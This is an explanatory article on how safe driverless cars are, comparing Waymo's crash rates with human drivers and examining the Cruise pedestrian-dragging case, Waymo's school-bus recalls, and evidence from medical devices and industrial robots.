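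The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, largely by Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), the newest paper Waymo cites. Compared with the human benchmarks, they found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99) and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries (39 to 99).

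Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did their own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, a preprint). They read the crash reports and counted the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68 per cent lower, with an interval from 60 to 75. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 in Los Angeles and 35 in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rates were about the same.

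This analysis is independent, but it relies on company data. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the companies write the crash reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to determine from such reports which vehicle had hit the other. The model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed that it was, because the model's answers tended to follow the company's wording. Teoh and colleagues relied on human readers, who may be harder to mislead, and required at least two of the three to agree.

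### What makes a comparison fair?

The comparison should cover the same kinds of road for the cars and the human drivers. Both analyses leave out freeways, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Both sides of the comparison also need the same definition of a crash. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any physical contact, including some that a human driver would ignore. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they kept in their analysis were possibly worth reporting to the police. In 41 per cent of the collisions between vehicles or with objects that Waymo has reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The 797 Waymo crashes in six months counted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) may therefore include many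 minor ones.

NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate in its comparison by 47 per cent (1 ÷ 0.68) to compensate. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

Analysts can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. If they divide Waymo's crashes by its miles, they have to count every crashed vehicle on the human side. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each human crash only once would make a fleet that drives as well as people look nearly twice as bad.

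The two analyses agree on the overall reduction in injury crashes, but the rates behind it are very different:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's data page | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Human drivers, San Francisco only | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Reduction, San Francisco only | 90 per cent | 76 per cent |

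Overall, Waymo's method counts about two and a half times as many injury crashes as Teoh and colleagues' method does, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, so the ratio between the two groups hardly changes. In San Francisco, however, the human benchmarks differ by a factor of five. Waymo focuses on the dense streets where its cars drive and corrects for unreported injuries, while Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. The direction of the San Francisco result is therefore much more certain than its size.

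Police practice probably affects San Francisco's figures too, as Streetsblog (2026) suggests. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, 53 per cent of human drivers' crashes around San Francisco injured someone, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix. Crashes around San Francisco are unlikely to be that much more severe. If minor crashes there are seldom reported to the police, the data understate the human crash rate, and the 35 per cent reduction is too low.

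Empty cars bias the injury comparison in Waymo's favour. About half of the driverless Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of similar human crashes, and that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of this gap. But empty cars explain only part of the improvement, because crashes that set off airbags fell just as much as injury crashes, and airbags open whether or not anybody is in the car.

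### Have the cars driven far enough to judge deaths?

Waymo publishes no separate death rate because it does not think it has driven enough miles. The 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough only if nobody died, and people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

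A rough calculation supports Waymo's caution. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be involved in about six over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in only two, the result would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, because average drivers would have two or fewer by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and the standard is 5 per cent or less.

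Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in them. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other vehicle. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulator. The fall in serious injuries is better evidence that deaths will fall too, though it does not show by how much.

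### What do the critics say?

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center and once advised NHTSA, is among the best-known critics. In her early analyses of crash reports, she concluded that driverless cars had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Such results depend heavily on how an analyst matches human crashes to the minor contacts that companies had to report. The newer studies, in which this matching is more careful, find that Waymo's cars have fewer non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

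Cummings has also argued that self-driving cars brake for obstacles that are not there and get hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into human-driven ones, although the interval runs from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more. Waymo reports 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, against 169 expected. Its cars do not seem to have more of these crashes than human drivers do, but the improvement is one of the smallest for any type of crash, and these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts do not show how many of the cars had braked needlessly, so Cummings may still be right about some of the crashes.

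Cummings has more recently criticised how driverless cars handle unusual situations. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), she predicts severe traffic jams if the cars freeze among Washington's motorcades, protests and closed roads. Waymo replies that it has tested there for almost two years, with a trained driver at the wheel for more than 300,000 miles. Her worry has some basis. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that many of the cars sat still in busy streets during a power cut in San Francisco. Domonoske's *Are robotaxis finally here?* (2026) describes how the Waymo she had called got in the way of builders moving a large truck. Neither event would appear in a table of injuries, although a stalled car could delay an ambulance.

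According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary figures can serve as publicity that plays down minor incidents and rare failures. That possibility is a good reason to study individual failures as well, but it doesn't make the summary figures wrong.

Other critics object to the benchmark because human averages include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes, which a new car full of sensors ought to beat. Waymo's advantage was almost as large over newer cars in an insurance study that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with the company. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. No similar comparison excludes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both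 average and attentive drivers legitimate benchmarks. A city deciding whether driverless taxis would reduce injuries needs the average driver, but an engineer asking whether a particular crash was avoidable should use an attentive one.

### What other companies disclose

No one can calculate similar crash rates for other driverless fleets, because Waymo is the only American company that publishes enough mileage data. Teoh and colleagues found 10 possibly reportable crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, but without enough mileage data they could not tell whether that is a good record. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Companies can also redact their accounts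 of a crash, and some have redacted the whole account.

Tesla publishes figures for a different product, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports testimony by a Tesla vice-president that cars using it drive 5.1 million miles per major collision, against a US average of 699,000. That seven-fold difference measures the software and an attentive owner together. It may also reflect newer cars and easier roads, so it provides little evidence about how Tesla's cars would perform without supervision. In January 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin without a safety monitor in the car. NHTSA has been investigating the supervised system after dozens of reports of crashes and traffic violations.

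Jang included every company by comparing the kinds of crash rather than the number. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers strike another vehicle about as often as they are struck, while driverless cars struck others only about an eighth as often as others struck them. The ratio was similar without the dominant operator, although very few crashes remained. Drivers who rarely cause crashes would show this pattern, but so could a company with far too many crashes of every kind.

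### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent later reconstructed the events for a review that Cruise had commissioned.

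The car's software had recognised a pedestrian but lost track of her after the first impact, when she was on the ground. Her legs remained visible to a side camera, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person. A separate program detected the collision but misclassified it as an impact on the car's side.

Planning then worked as intended. The car was designed to pull over and clear the lane after a minor side impact. It moved about 20 feet, reached nearly 8 mph, and stopped when it detected a slipping wheel.

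Testing was unlikely to reveal the problem by chance. When Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar event with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A hazard analysis such as STPA could have found the problem without any driving. The analyst takes the command "pull over after a collision" and asks when it would be unsafe, and "when somebody is under the car" is an obvious answer. The recall changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after such a collision. Stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous, but engineers can weigh those dangers in advance.

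The way Cruise reported the crash made the consequences worse. Employees showed regulators a video of it, but the company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that Cruise settled with the injured woman for roughly $10 million and that California regulators, who concluded that the company had been less than truthful, fined it. In 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. General Motors closed Cruise that December. To prevent misleading reports like these, a company needs a rule that the full recording goes to the regulator before anyone decides how to present it, since hazard analysis would not prevent them.

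### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while the signals were still on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation.

The cars had to wait for the bus but also avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and these two requirements could conflict. Both had been in the software for some time without trouble. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as obstructing the bus, and the car moved off.

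A new version of one part, though presumably better at its own task, disrupted a planner whose rules had suited the old version. This kind of fault makes learned components hard to update, although the recall report does not state whether the changed part was a neural network.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, three days before the first related police citation. Engineers traced the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Austin's school district counted 19 violations. According to The Washington Times, school officials said five of them came after Waymo had told the district that updated software solved the problem. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software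 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed the new software was sufficient.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the next failure, which involved a human assistant and happened in Austin on 12 January. The report is from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

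Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established whether the later incidents share the original cause.

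Several ordinary practices could have caught the first fault. Systems engineers look for conflicting requirements and decide which takes priority, and waiting for children should take priority over keeping traffic moving. Change control would have required Waymo to repeat its school-bus tests on the new release. Those tests would have had to run the whole car in a simulator until the bus drove away, because a test that ends when the car stops can't detect that it leaves too early. For the January failure, engineers using STPA would treat the remote assistant as another controller who can give a wrong command. They could then design the car to require a second opinion before passing anything it had identified from its own cameras as a possible school bus.

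Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they add nothing to Waymo's crash rates. The evidence came from cameras on the buses, police citations and the company's monitoring. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeat one dangerous mistake in every car that runs the same software.

### Medical devices and factory robots

The record for medical devices consists mostly of recalls. In 2025, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This suggests that some makers left customers to find faults that a trial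 could have found. But a recall can be for a trivial defect, and nobody counts how often doctors use each device, so the study does not measure the rate of harm. Most of these devices also interpret scans and do not move anything, so they are only loosely comparable to a car that brakes itself.

Industrial robots have a longer record, nearly all of it from machines without learned components. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Engineers kept that number low mainly by putting fences between robots and people, with switches that cut the power when a gate opens. Many of the deaths happened during maintenance, when workers had to go inside the fences. A fence protects people even when the robot's software fails, but a driverless taxi can't be fenced off from them. As factories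 remove fences so that people and robots can work together, they will depend more on sensors, and the old record will become a weaker guide.

### What produced Waymo's results?

Waymo's low crash rates could come from its safety engineering, its data and models, its limits on where the cars drive, or the people who assist the cars remotely. The company uses all four in every city, so the crash rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

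Waymo checks each software release against set criteria and maintains a safety case, as safety engineers recommend, but the public has mostly the company's own description of this work. Crash records do not establish whether Waymo's driverless cars were safer than Cruise's, although both companies operated in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's cars were definitely or possibly the main cause of 22 per cent of their 41 reportable driverless crashes, against 16 per cent of 64 for Waymo's. Chance could easily produce that difference, and nobody can compare the crash rates without Cruise's mileage. The clearest evidence for safety engineering comes from two specific cases. Field monitoring found the school-bus fault before anyone was hurt, and the Cruise case shows what can happen when a company overlooks a hazard.

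Machine-learning researchers would expect more data and better models to explain Waymo's safety record. Its rate of injury crashes fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues, but those rates are based on only 14 crashes in total. The improvement is less obvious over a longer period. A 2017 study found that Google's earlier test cars, which had safety drivers, crashed 64 per cent less often than human drivers. The latest figure is 68 per cent, despite a decade of progress in neural networks. The newer cars work without a driver on harder streets, so keeping a similar margin may itself be a great achievement.

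Much of the safety gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers may exist because the cars obey speed limits, can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, and watch every direction at once. They have 97 per cent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes, a type that often involves speed, alcohol or inattention. Obeying a speed limit doesn't require a large model. But a car couldn't drive in a city without good learned perception, so the networks may be indispensable even if they aren't the reason the cars do better than people.

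Waymo could provide better evidence on this question by comparing software versions. It installs new software gradually, so old and new versions drive the same streets for several days, and comparing them would isolate the effect of a release. Serious crashes are too rare for such a short test, but hard braking, near misses and illegal passing of buses might be frequent enough. Waymo's published figures combine all versions because the company wants enough miles for reliable statistics.

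Restricting where and when automated cars drive prevents some crashes. In 2026, Waymo recalled software that might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. Waymo had no full repair ready, so it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. Engineers intend the operational design domain to be used this way. Crash comparisons with human drivers exclude freeways, which removes part of the advantage Waymo gains from restricted driving, but not all of it. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, though the human data lack a speed limit for almost a quarter of cases. The cities in Waymo's figures also get little snow.

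Limits on speed may need to go further. A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place.

Remote assistants probably prevent few crashes directly, because an emergency is over before they can respond. Waymo says its assistants give advice but never drive, and that the car's software can reject advice it classifies as unsafe. Assistants may help most by freeing cars that would otherwise be stranded, which makes a driverless service practical. The federal crash database does not distinguish advice from remote driving, so outside researchers cannot measure how remote advice affects crashes.

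These causes also depend on each other. Tighter limits mean fewer unfamiliar scenes, so the networks make fewer mistakes and the cars send fewer requests for help. If each of the four halved the crash rate, together they would cut it by 94 per cent, and removing any one would double the number of crashes that remained. Each group of specialists could truthfully claim to prevent half of the crashes that would happen without its work, but a city that copied only one of the four would get a fleet with eight times Waymo's crash rate.
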